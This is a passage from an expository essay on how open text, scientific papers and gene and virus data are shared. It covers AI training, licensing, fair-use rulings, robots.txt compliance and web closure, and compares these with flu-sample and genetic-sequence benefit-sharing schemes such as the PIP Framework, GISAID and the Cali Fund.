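No company has to pay, because the public site stays open. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation therefore also slows down certain scrapers. This makes the paid service more attractive. As at Stack Overflow, the money goes to the host and not to the people who wrote the text, but Wikipedia's host is a charity that spends it on the encyclopedia.

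### White's argument and the wish for limits

Some people who publish under open licences want to restrict what AI companies do with their work. Molly White's 2025 essay on the subject, which uses Wikipedia as its main example, compares them to an editor who finds a carefully researched article on sale as an e-book and thinks, "Wait, no, not like that." Contributors offered their work so that everyone could learn from it, but very rich companies now profit from it and give nothing back. Some contributors have moved to licences that forbid commercial use or put their work behind logins or paywalls, and some artists have taken down their online galleries.

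White finds the reaction understandable but thinks it destroys what the contributors set out to build. No licence can exclude every use its author might dislike and still be open. Stricter terms may not work anyway, since AI companies have trained on fully copyrighted books and articles. Barriers also stop the wrong people, because paywalls exclude those who cannot pay and tests that ask visitors to prove they are human exclude some disabled people. White sees no reason to mind if a child learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat and never opens Wikipedia.

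She worries that companies will ruin the projects they depend on. They put a heavy load on the servers, and most of them give answers that do not mention Wikipedia, so readers never learn that they can edit or support it. She thinks this is foolish even from the companies' point of view, because they are "destroying their own food supply". She wants them to pay for heavy use, as Enterprise customers do, and to name their sources. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, is also happy for AI models to train on it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Wikipedia Monetizes AI Access as Big Tech Scales Data Use*.

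The case for restriction is stronger where contributors ask only for what the licence already requires, such as attribution. An editor who objects to an AI answer that uses Wikipedia without credit is defending the licence's open terms. A ban on commercial use is harder to justify because thousands of people hold the rights to Wikipedia's text, and a new licence could not recall copies already released under the old one. It would mostly bind future reusers who respect licences, including small publishers and schools that charge fees.

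White is less convincing on enforcement. She proposes agreements that build on contract and labour law, with collective bargaining between AI companies and the communities that supply them. Unions can bargain because they can stop work, but a company that already has the articles loses little if editors refuse to sign. Editors could withhold only future articles and corrections, which would leave the encyclopedia out of date for everyone.

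Attribution may also bring back fewer readers than she hopes. Henner cites research in which people clicked through from AI chatbots 0.33% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Google Search. He suggests that Wikipedia find other ways to show editors that their work is reaching people. The Foundation's draft plan includes a tool that would show editors how often sites such as Google and TikTok link to their pages, but it would not count chatbot answers that don't include a link.

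## Scientific papers and web pages as training data

All Wikipedia editors accept a licence that lets companies copy their text. Few scientists have made such a clear choice about their papers, which reach AI companies by several routes. The route determines whether anyone gets paid and whether anyone asks the author's permission.

### How a paper reaches a model

A mathematician who posts a paper on arXiv keeps the copyright and picks a licence. The standard licence lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives nobody else permission to reuse it, while some alternatives let anyone reuse it with credit. arXiv offers papers under both kinds of licence for bulk download from Amazon's servers, and downloaders pay Amazon for the transfer. Meta disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its first LLaMA model on arXiv papers, among many other sources.

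Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying the web since 2008 and gives its archive away, collects papers from journal sites and authors' own pages. Developers remove duplicates and junk from the archive to make training sets. These filtered versions made up more than 80% of the text used to train GPT-3 and Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

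To get papers behind a paywall, several AI companies have used pirate libraries, websites that hand out unauthorised copies of books and articles. Publishers also sell access. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its academic content. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they were not told beforehand and could not opt out. A publisher with thousands of authors can ask for their consent, as Cambridge University Press did when it asked its authors to opt in.

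| Route | Who gets paid | Who asks the author |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Amazon, for the download | arXiv, once, when the author picks a licence |
| Open-access journal | The publisher, often through a fee from the author's university | The publisher, once, before publication |
| Common Crawl | Nobody | Nobody, though the website's owner can refuse |
| Pirate library | Nobody, unless a lawsuit succeeds | Nobody |
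| Publisher's deal | The publisher, and some book authors through royalties | Some publishers |

Journals seldom pay scientists for their articles, which scientists write to be read and cited. A publisher that sells articles to an AI company earns money from them a second time. The author may earn nothing and may lose citations if people read a model's answer instead of the paper.

### The Leiden Declaration

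In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they released on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Nine days later, Harris (2026), one of the sixteen, reported in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the declaration had more than 2,100 signatures, and the total has since passed 2,600.

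The group wrote that technologies that draw on "the published mathematical commons" undermine attribution, because models often don't cite the people whose work they combine. It also objected to companies obtaining papers by exploiting licences and access arrangements "not made with artificial intelligence in mind" or by breaking copyright.

As a remedy, the group asked mathematical societies to draft sample contracts. It wrote that nobody should use material as training data without consent, and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. A consent rule would exclude papers whose authors don't respond, while an opt-out would allow companies to use them. Most authors never reply to such questions, and many are dead, so the choice of rule would determine whether companies could train on most of the literature. Neither rule would remove papers from models already trained on them.

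In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who worked on the declaration, said that companies are building AI with the work of mathematicians who never wanted to be involved, "without their consent". Jim Portegies, who led the project, complained that the exchange is one-sided. Almost anyone can read modern mathematics for free, but Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, its system for solving competition problems.

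Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, thought the model's record of its reasoning suggested that it had used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes him asking whether the three had imagined an AI using their work for headline results that might be worth a lot of money. He also asked whether mathematicians who post their work on arXiv "all implicitly want it to be freely available to AI as well".

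Wang could name the three because he understood the proof and knew the literature. Someone who reads a theorem in a chatbot's answer usually has no one with that knowledge to help. But the working group gave no figures for missing citations, so it is hard to say how much credit authors have lost.

### The case for letting machines read

Scientists who publish openly have long invited machines to read their work. The Budapest Open Access Initiative, a founding statement of the open access movement from 2002, called for papers that any user could crawl for indexing and "pass them as data to software". Authors would keep control over the integrity of their work and the right to be properly cited. An AI company that trains on open papers is doing roughly what the movement hoped for, except when its model repeats a result without naming the author.

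Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, takes a similar view in *Sharing in the Age of AI*. It holds that ideas and facts belong to everyone, and that copying a work to extract them should be lawful. But it opposes large companies that treat open data as a resource for profit and control, and wants those who benefit most to give something back. It considers a simple choice between opting in and opting out too crude.

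Others defend open access to data on practical grounds. Castro (2026) argues in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that strict rules will push AI development into more permissive countries. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Tori Noble points out that journalists, researchers and archives also depend on automated copying, and that the restrictions the AI companies' critics want would harm them too.

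The Leiden group told mathematicians to follow the principles of open science, so those who signed endorsed continued sharing along with their complaint. They and Creative Commons both want credit to be given, and disagree mostly about permission. Whether companies need permission is a legal question.

### What courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider, among other things, how much the purpose of the new use differs from the original and whether the use harms the market for the work. Plaintiffs, including academic publishers, had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Eight more copyright suits followed in November (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

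| Case | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not; settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025 | Books | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, appeal, September 2026 | Summaries of points of law | Not fair use |
| OpenAI cases in New York | News articles and books | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |

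The first two rulings came from trial judges in the same Californian district. The Daily Journal reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, after Judge William Alsup ruled against the company over the pirated library. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026. The settlement paid the rights holders of books but not researchers whose journal articles were in the same pirate libraries.

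Judge Vince Chhabria was less friendly to the companies. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because the writers suing it argued their case so poorly. The two judges reached the same result for conflicting reasons, so their agreement is weaker than it looks.

ROSS, a start-up, built a legal search tool with material derived from the short summaries in Westlaw, a database of court decisions. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against ROSS. The decision was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to rely on it anyway (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May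 Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

Mills reads the decision broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. If other courts agree, every deal a publisher signs with an AI company will help the next publisher win in court. But the judges' remark about generative AI is a reason to doubt Mills's reading.

The ruling may also matter to scientists because of how it treats "merger", the principle that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied this principle. Merger might apply to summaries of points of law and to statements of theorems. If copyright protects such sentences, a company could infringe it by copying statements that mathematicians can hardly phrase differently.

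In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is due to decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft could train on news articles and books without permission. The companies say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while publishers say the copying creates competing products. By 6 November Stein had allowed 56 outside briefs (Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI quotes 20 of them in its favour, including one from the US government (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

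OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. The figure comes from one side's expert and is about how often ChatGPT repeats articles. It isn't evidence about the complaint that OpenAI copied millions of articles to build the model.

Researchers may gain little however courts decide whether training AI on their papers is fair use. If it is, companies need no licence and can ignore a licence's attribution requirement, as some programmers fear they can with open-source code. If it isn't, companies often need permission from the publisher that holds the copyright.

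The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For works published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Universities and other research organisations may also mine works for science under a separate permission that rights holders cannot opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights holders' reservations.

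A machine-readable refusal of AI training usually goes in a file that the website's operator controls, so a mathematician who objects can't edit the file on arXiv or the publisher's site.

### robots.txt and who obeys it

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. Each entry names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not copy. A Dutch engineer proposed the format in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. According to the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization", which means they are requests.

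AI companies now publish different names for bots that serve different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to open a page at a user's request, so a site can in principle refuse to let its pages be used for training and still appear in AI search results.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University tested whether crawlers obey a website's robots.txt file. They used four versions of the file on one busy university website, each for two weeks. The first was the ordinary file, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited most crawlers to one section of the site, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that complied with the two strictest versions.

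| Crawler | Company | One section only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |

A complete ban therefore worked on the best-known American AI companies, but a partial ban often failed. However, Kim and colleagues identified crawlers by the names they gave, and some programs give false names. "Headless" browsers, which scrapers often use without identifying themselves, obeyed the complete ban in about 1% of requests. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in that test never opened the file.

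A company that respects a site's block on its training crawler may still end up training on the site's text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a site that blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. If a user asks ChatGPT to read a page on that site, and OpenAI later trains on users' conversations without filtering them, the page can enter the training data.

### How much of the web has closed

The standard baseline is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the volunteer Data Provenance Initiative. It audited the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training sets made from Common Crawl. The sample included the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each set, 3,950 in total after removing overlap, and 10,000 sites chosen at random from those in all three. The researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web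 pages, to retrieve each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

Text counted as restricted if its site completely barred at least one member of a group made up of five AI developers and non-profit archives such as Common Crawl. In the full training sets, the restricted share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. On the largest sites it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for the news sites among them. Terms of service restricted more text, about 45% of C4, although most crawlers don't read them.

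The headline figures overstate how much text any one developer lost access to. On the largest sites in C4, robots.txt files barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. Many site owners probably did not know about the smaller crawlers or had copied a wrong name. For example, 4.5% of sites blocked names that Anthropic said it did not use, but not its real crawler. The restrictions also apply only to new copying, and the old training sets are still in circulation.

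Later counts measure websites rather than text, so they don't extend the 2024 series directly. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites and found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Only 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. Among education sites, 9.0% blocked GPTBot. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that about three-quarters of the news publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

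Most start-ups don't block training crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026 and found that 18 of them, or 3.2%, blocked one. This low count is consistent with start-ups' motives, since they want people to find them and their websites are mostly advertising, though Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of visibility in AI search.

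Some kinds of sites block AI crawlers more than others, which changes the mix of text available for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low. In FineWeb, a widely used training set, the share of text from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release.

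The feared decline in educational text has not happened. More than 20% of the older text in FineWeb's educational subset came from pages that now bar Common Crawl, yet the share of new text that passed the same quality test rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A model scored the text, and it may favor polished prose written by another model. Still, the figures don't support the idea that developers are running out of educational material.

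### Prices and signals

Site owners used to let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent them readers. According to mid-2025 Cloudflare figures cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells protection from crawlers, and crawlers that collect training data were never meant to send visitors. Even so, the old exchange of pages for readers does not cover copying for training.

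In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default and introduced pay-per-crawl, a type of charge that Stack Overflow now uses. When a crawler requests a page, the server responds with a price. The crawler can repeat the request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. Site owners can choose whether to charge each crawler, admit it for free or block it. Unlike robots.txt, this system can actually block crawlers, at least those Cloudflare can identify. The money goes to whoever runs the website, which for a scientific paper would be the journal or archive.

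Some newspapers use robots.txt as a bargaining tool. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several others allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of its competitors because of licence agreements.

Creative Commons proposed a gentler scheme, CC Signals, in June 2025. The holder of a collection would attach a machine-readable statement allowing AI use on a condition, such as giving credit or contributing money or other support. This is closer to what the Leiden group wants than simple permission or refusal, and it draws on the idea that a commons needs rules its users accept. But the scheme relies mainly on goodwill, and Creative Commons was still developing it in May 2026. Cloudflare offers a simpler line for robots.txt that lets sites set separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of their 569 sites.

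### Archives on the wrong side of the barrier

Barriers against AI companies also stop other crawlers. In the 2024 audit, 83% of sites that barred at least one of the organisations barred Common Crawl, and 32% barred the Internet Archive. Common Crawl supplies data to AI developers, but researchers in many fields have also cited it in more than 10,000 articles. Longpre and colleagues call academics and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of the dispute.

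*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 340 local American news sites were limiting crawlers from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that the number had grown by more than 50% since January. Most of the sites belong to a few newspaper chains. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive's copies, but none had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened. The Internet Archive says it limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for scraping.

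These publishers are giving up a public record to prevent a harm they haven't demonstrated, though they may still be acting sensibly from their own point of view. A chain that blocks the archive loses almost nothing, because the loss falls on historians and readers, and it keeps any gain in the price of a licence. Hardin's herdsman also kept the gain while most of the loss fell on others, but he did the damage by using a shared resource rather than closing it.

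In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, the legal scholars Katyal, Morten and Dean do call this a tragedy. They argue that AI firms protect their own training data and methods as trade secrets while collecting other people's work, which leads website owners to respond with paywalls and blocks. They expect overlapping licences to follow, which would leave researchers unable to get material that used to be open. Their proposals include requiring companies to disclose what they trained on.

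They make a preliminary argument without data, and the similar forecast about biomedical patents was mostly wrong. Scientists and companies often found ways around those patents, but researchers can't study a news page that no archive saved. Longpre and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to get eight years of robots.txt files, so every site that blocks it also makes future audits of AI restrictions harder.

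## Flu viruses and gene sequences: what followed when suppliers held back

AI companies already have copies of most of the text they want, so writers have little left to bargain with. But flu viruses keep changing, so a company that wants to make a vaccine against a new strain has usually needed a sample from a country where people caught it. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the bird flu virus H5N1 to the World Health Organization (WHO), and asked for better access to vaccines in return for sharing them.

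### Indonesia's withdrawal

WHO had coordinated a flu-monitoring network for about half a century. National laboratories sent in patient samples, and WHO's partner laboratories studied them to see which strains were spreading and which a vaccine should target. Vaccine companies could get the viruses for free, and the countries that supplied them had no special claim on the vaccines.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) explains that Indonesia reportedly withheld virus samples because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the products.

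A laboratory can grow more virus from a single sample, so Indonesia could still use the virus after the company took it. But two people can't use the same dose of vaccine, and there were far too few doses. An Indonesian official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007) put manufacturers' capacity at 40 million doses for more than 6 billion people. Even ten times that many would have covered only about 7% of them. Indonesia also had the most to fear. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018) reports 116 human cases there between July 2005 and December 2007, the most in the world, with 81% of them fatal, or about 94 deaths.

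The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties. An adviser to the Indonesian health minister denied this in the Taipei Times (2008). He said the country wanted a system to keep pandemic vaccines within reach of developing nations, such as a trust that would buy in bulk or charge poorer countries less.

Indonesia withheld its samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. Meanwhile, WHO had little information about the virus in the country where it was killing the most people, and laboratories could not update their diagnostic tests for Indonesian strains. H5N1 did not start to spread easily between people in those months, so the withholding mainly exposed the world to a risk that did not materialize. The United States and Japan offered six developing countries,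 including Indonesia, a total of $18 million (an average of $3 million each) for vaccine factories and a stockpile, but this did not end the stand-off.

Indonesia found legal support in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control over the genetic resources in their territory. Users need the country's consent and have to agree terms with it. Fidler thinks these rules are a poor fit for a deadly virus. Governments wrote them to stop companies from turning poor countries' plants and animals into products without giving anything back, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everybody wanted to wipe it out. But WHO was asking for samples that Indonesian hospitals had collected from patients and a Jakarta laboratory had tested. That work is a good reason to reward Indonesia, but a weaker one for letting it own the virus.

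The American delegation to WHO's governing assembly argued that withholding viruses would break the revised International Health Regulations, a treaty that came into force in June 2007. The treaty requires countries to give WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. Fidler also describes the opposite reading, in which "information" means facts and does not include virus samples. On that reading, a country might have to give WHO a virus's gene sequence but not the virus itself.

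*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) sets out Indonesia's position and says that most developing countries supported it. In May 2007 WHO's members asked for a vaccine stockpile, affordable pandemic vaccines and standard terms for sharing viruses. The talks dragged on. In 2009 a new H1N1 flu spread around the world, and the quarrel over who would get vaccine broke out again, as *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts.

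### The bargain of 2011

WHO's members finally adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal strains. Countries still send samples to the network for free. A company outside the network that wants one of these viruses must sign a contract with WHO.

The contract requires a vaccine or drug manufacturer to choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Two similar options cover antiviral drugs. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with or without royalties. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed. Their promises take effect only in a flu pandemic, and there has not been one since, so nobody knows how well manufacturers would keep them if governments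 were competing for doses.

Even if the commitments held, the amounts would be modest. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year and set aside 10%, WHO would have 400 million, enough to give one dose each to 5% of the world's 8 billion people.

Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year for its upkeep, which was about half its running costs when WHO's members set the sum. WHO has collected well over $250 million, and full payment from 2012 to 2025 would have brought in $392 million. Most of the money has gone to preparations such as better laboratories in poorer countries, and WHO keeps a share in reserve for an emergency. Like Wikimedia Enterprise's customers, the companies are paying for a service they rely on, but under the PIP Framework they also owe something to those who supply the viruses.

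Indonesia's withdrawal got results, although it took more than four years. It worked because Indonesia controlled something companies needed and could not copy, and because negotiators found a way to get something in return, by requiring everyone outside the network to sign an agreement before receiving the virus.

That control has since weakened. In 2013, when a bird flu called H7N9 began killing people in China, Chinese scientists quickly posted its gene sequences online. A team from the drug company Novartis and its partners used such sequences to build a candidate vaccine virus without waiting for a sample. The PIP Framework's contract applies to the physical material, so a manufacturer that works only from the sequence may never have to sign it.

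### What genome scientists asked of one another

Genome scientists had already argued about what the users of sequences owe to the people who produce them. In Bermuda in February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, agreed that laboratories would release any stretch longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. The Bermuda Principles were much stricter than the rules of the Protein Data Bank, which let biologists keep a structure hidden until their paper appears. Laboratories complied largely because their funders made release a condition of funding.

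The principles put no obligation on users. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public project and to sell access to the results. It downloaded the public data and combined them with its own. Celera reported in *Science* in 2001 that its own sequencing had covered the genome about 5.1 times over and that the public data added another 2.9, a little over a third of the total. Celera did not put its sequence in the public databases, and it limited how much academics could download without a further agreement. The public data remained available, but the public scientists had helped a competitor that didn't share on the same terms. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced subsequent research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

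At a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale, scientists agreed that large projects should go on releasing data before publication, and that in return users should let the producers publish the first full analysis of their own data. This raises *s*, the credit a supplier can expect to keep, in the earlier sum about sharing an idea. The Toronto statement of 2009 extended the request to other kinds of large data sets. It also asked producers to announce early which analyses they planned, and to limit their claim to about a year so that nobody could reserve a subject indefinitely.

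The evidence on how well these requests worked is anecdotal. Producers of large genome projects generally did get to publish the main paper on their data, but they were also the people best placed to write it. The clearest case of a penalty involved a database whose users had to sign terms before they got the data. In 2009 a team at Yale withdrew a paper on the genetics of addiction from the journal *PNAS* soon after publication, because it had used another group's data from that database before an agreed embargo ended. Producers had no remedy beyond complaining when anyone could download their data anonymously.

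Many scientists shared anyway. On 11 January 2020, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the first public genome of the new coronavirus on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai. In an accompanying note, they invited everyone to use the data and asked anyone who wanted to publish on it to get in touch. Within two days, Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine.

### GenBank and GISAID

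The US National Institutes of Health runs GenBank, which puts no conditions of its own on the sequences it holds. Anyone can download them without giving a name, and GenBank exchanges data daily with partner databases in Europe and Japan.

Scientists proposed the GISAID database in 2006, when laboratories and governments were withholding bird flu sequences, and it opened in 2008. It is free, but users have to identify themselves and promise to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced each sample, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with people who haven't registered. These conditions make the data partly excludable, and they gave a country like Indonesia some assurance that others would not publish research on its viruses without crediting its laboratories or trying to involve them.

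By early 2023 GISAID held about 15 million coronavirus sequences, roughly twice as many as GenBank. GISAID's conditions on data use probably helped it attract sequences, but health agencies already used it for flu, its staff checked submissions quickly, and many laboratories sent the same sequences to both databases. The totals therefore can't show whether conditions bring in more data than openness does.

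GISAID's terms bar researchers from publishing the full data behind an analysis, which makes the analysis harder for others to check. In January 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging laboratories to put their coronavirus sequences in the unrestricted databases as well. Critics also say it is hard to find out who governs GISAID, and a 2023 investigation by *Science* described researchers who had lost access without a clear explanation.

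In March 2023, researchers outside China noticed that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID genetic data from swabs taken at the Wuhan market linked to many early covid cases. They found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs that had tested positive for it, and told WHO. GISAID suspended their access, saying they had broken its terms by releasing an analysis before the team that produced the data. The researchers replied that they had offered to collaborate.

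GISAID's scooping rule worked as its designers intended, in a case involving data relevant to the origin of a pandemic. Ostrom's design principles call for accountable monitors, but GISAID made the rule, judged the case and imposed the penalty, and it was unclear who could hear an appeal.

### The Cali Fund

Countries that wanted a share of the profits from their plants and microbes had the same trouble with sequences as WHO did. Once a sequence is in an open database, a company can use it without visiting the country or asking for a sample. In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a fund that companies should pay into instead. The Cali Fund, named after the Colombian city where they met, opened in February 2025.

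The rules are in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). "Digital sequence information" is the treaty's term for data such as gene sequences. The sectors that may benefit from it include drugs, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment and related technical services, such as artificial intelligence. Companies in these sectors owe nothing if they do not use sequence data, directly or indirectly. Universities and public databases are also exempt.

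The suggested payment is 1% of a company's yearly profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The two amounts are equal for a company whose profit is 10% of its revenue, and a company with a higher margin would pay less by choosing revenue. Only companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years, should pay at these rates: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company right at the sales and profit thresholds would owe $50,000 on either basis.

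The Cali Fund has received a seventh of that from the whole world. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, found it still empty five months after it opened. A British company called TierraViva AI made the first payment, $1,000, in November 2025. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that the UK government called it a "major milestone". The fund ended that year with $997, after $7 in interest and a $10 fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026).

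By 20 October 2026 two more companies had paid, bringing the total to $7,085, and another two had pledged $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI told the paper that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. This is the free-rider problem again, because a company that doesn't pay can still download the same data. The parties invited governments to give companies incentives to contribute, but a campaigner quoted in the article knew of no country that had passed or was discussing a law to do so.

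The drug industry gives other reasons. Its international federation says the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data to find medicines. Companies also fear paying twice, because a country with its own rules may not accept the certificate a contributor receives for having done its share for the year. But the absence of any penalty for not paying seems a simpler explanation for companies' reluctance than concerns about the certificate.

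The arrangements differ mostly in what happens before a user gets the material.

| | What a user must do first | What a user is asked to give | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank | Nothing | Nothing, though citing the data is customary | Nothing happens |
| GISAID | Register and accept the terms | Credit and an effort to collaborate | GISAID can cut off access |
| PIP Framework | Sign a contract, for companies outside the network | Vaccine, drugs or licences, plus an annual payment from companies that use the network | WHO has a contract to rely on |
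| Cali Fund | Nothing | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Nothing happens |

The parties deliberately kept access open because they recognised that research depends on it. They ask databases to tell users about the fund and record the country each sample came from, but not to turn anyone away.

The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity published a draft from the meeting's president that kept the suggested rates, proposed temporary certificates and would set up a working group to report to the next conference. It would allow no payouts before that conference unless the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts and that the next conference will be in 2028.

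Half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, who have waited a long time and received little. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups that supports them, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism could become another way to extract and sell poorer countries' genetic resources without their consent, which the groups consider worse than an empty fund.

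### The unfinished pandemic annex

After covid, WHO's members tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. They adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the hardest part, the sharing of pathogens and benefits, to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. The agreement's target is for WHO to receive 20% of the production of pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests, twice the flu contract's usual figure, with at least half of it donated.

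Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the members gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They disagree about where the viruses and data should be kept, who may pass them on, and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Negotiators still have to decide whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms on which WHO would bargain with each manufacturer.

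James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, disagrees with the whole approach. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that a country has little leverage over a virus that others can also supply, that tracing which company used which sequence may be impractical, and that restrictions would slow the research needed in a pandemic. He wants governments to impose the duty to share when they authorise and buy the vaccine instead.

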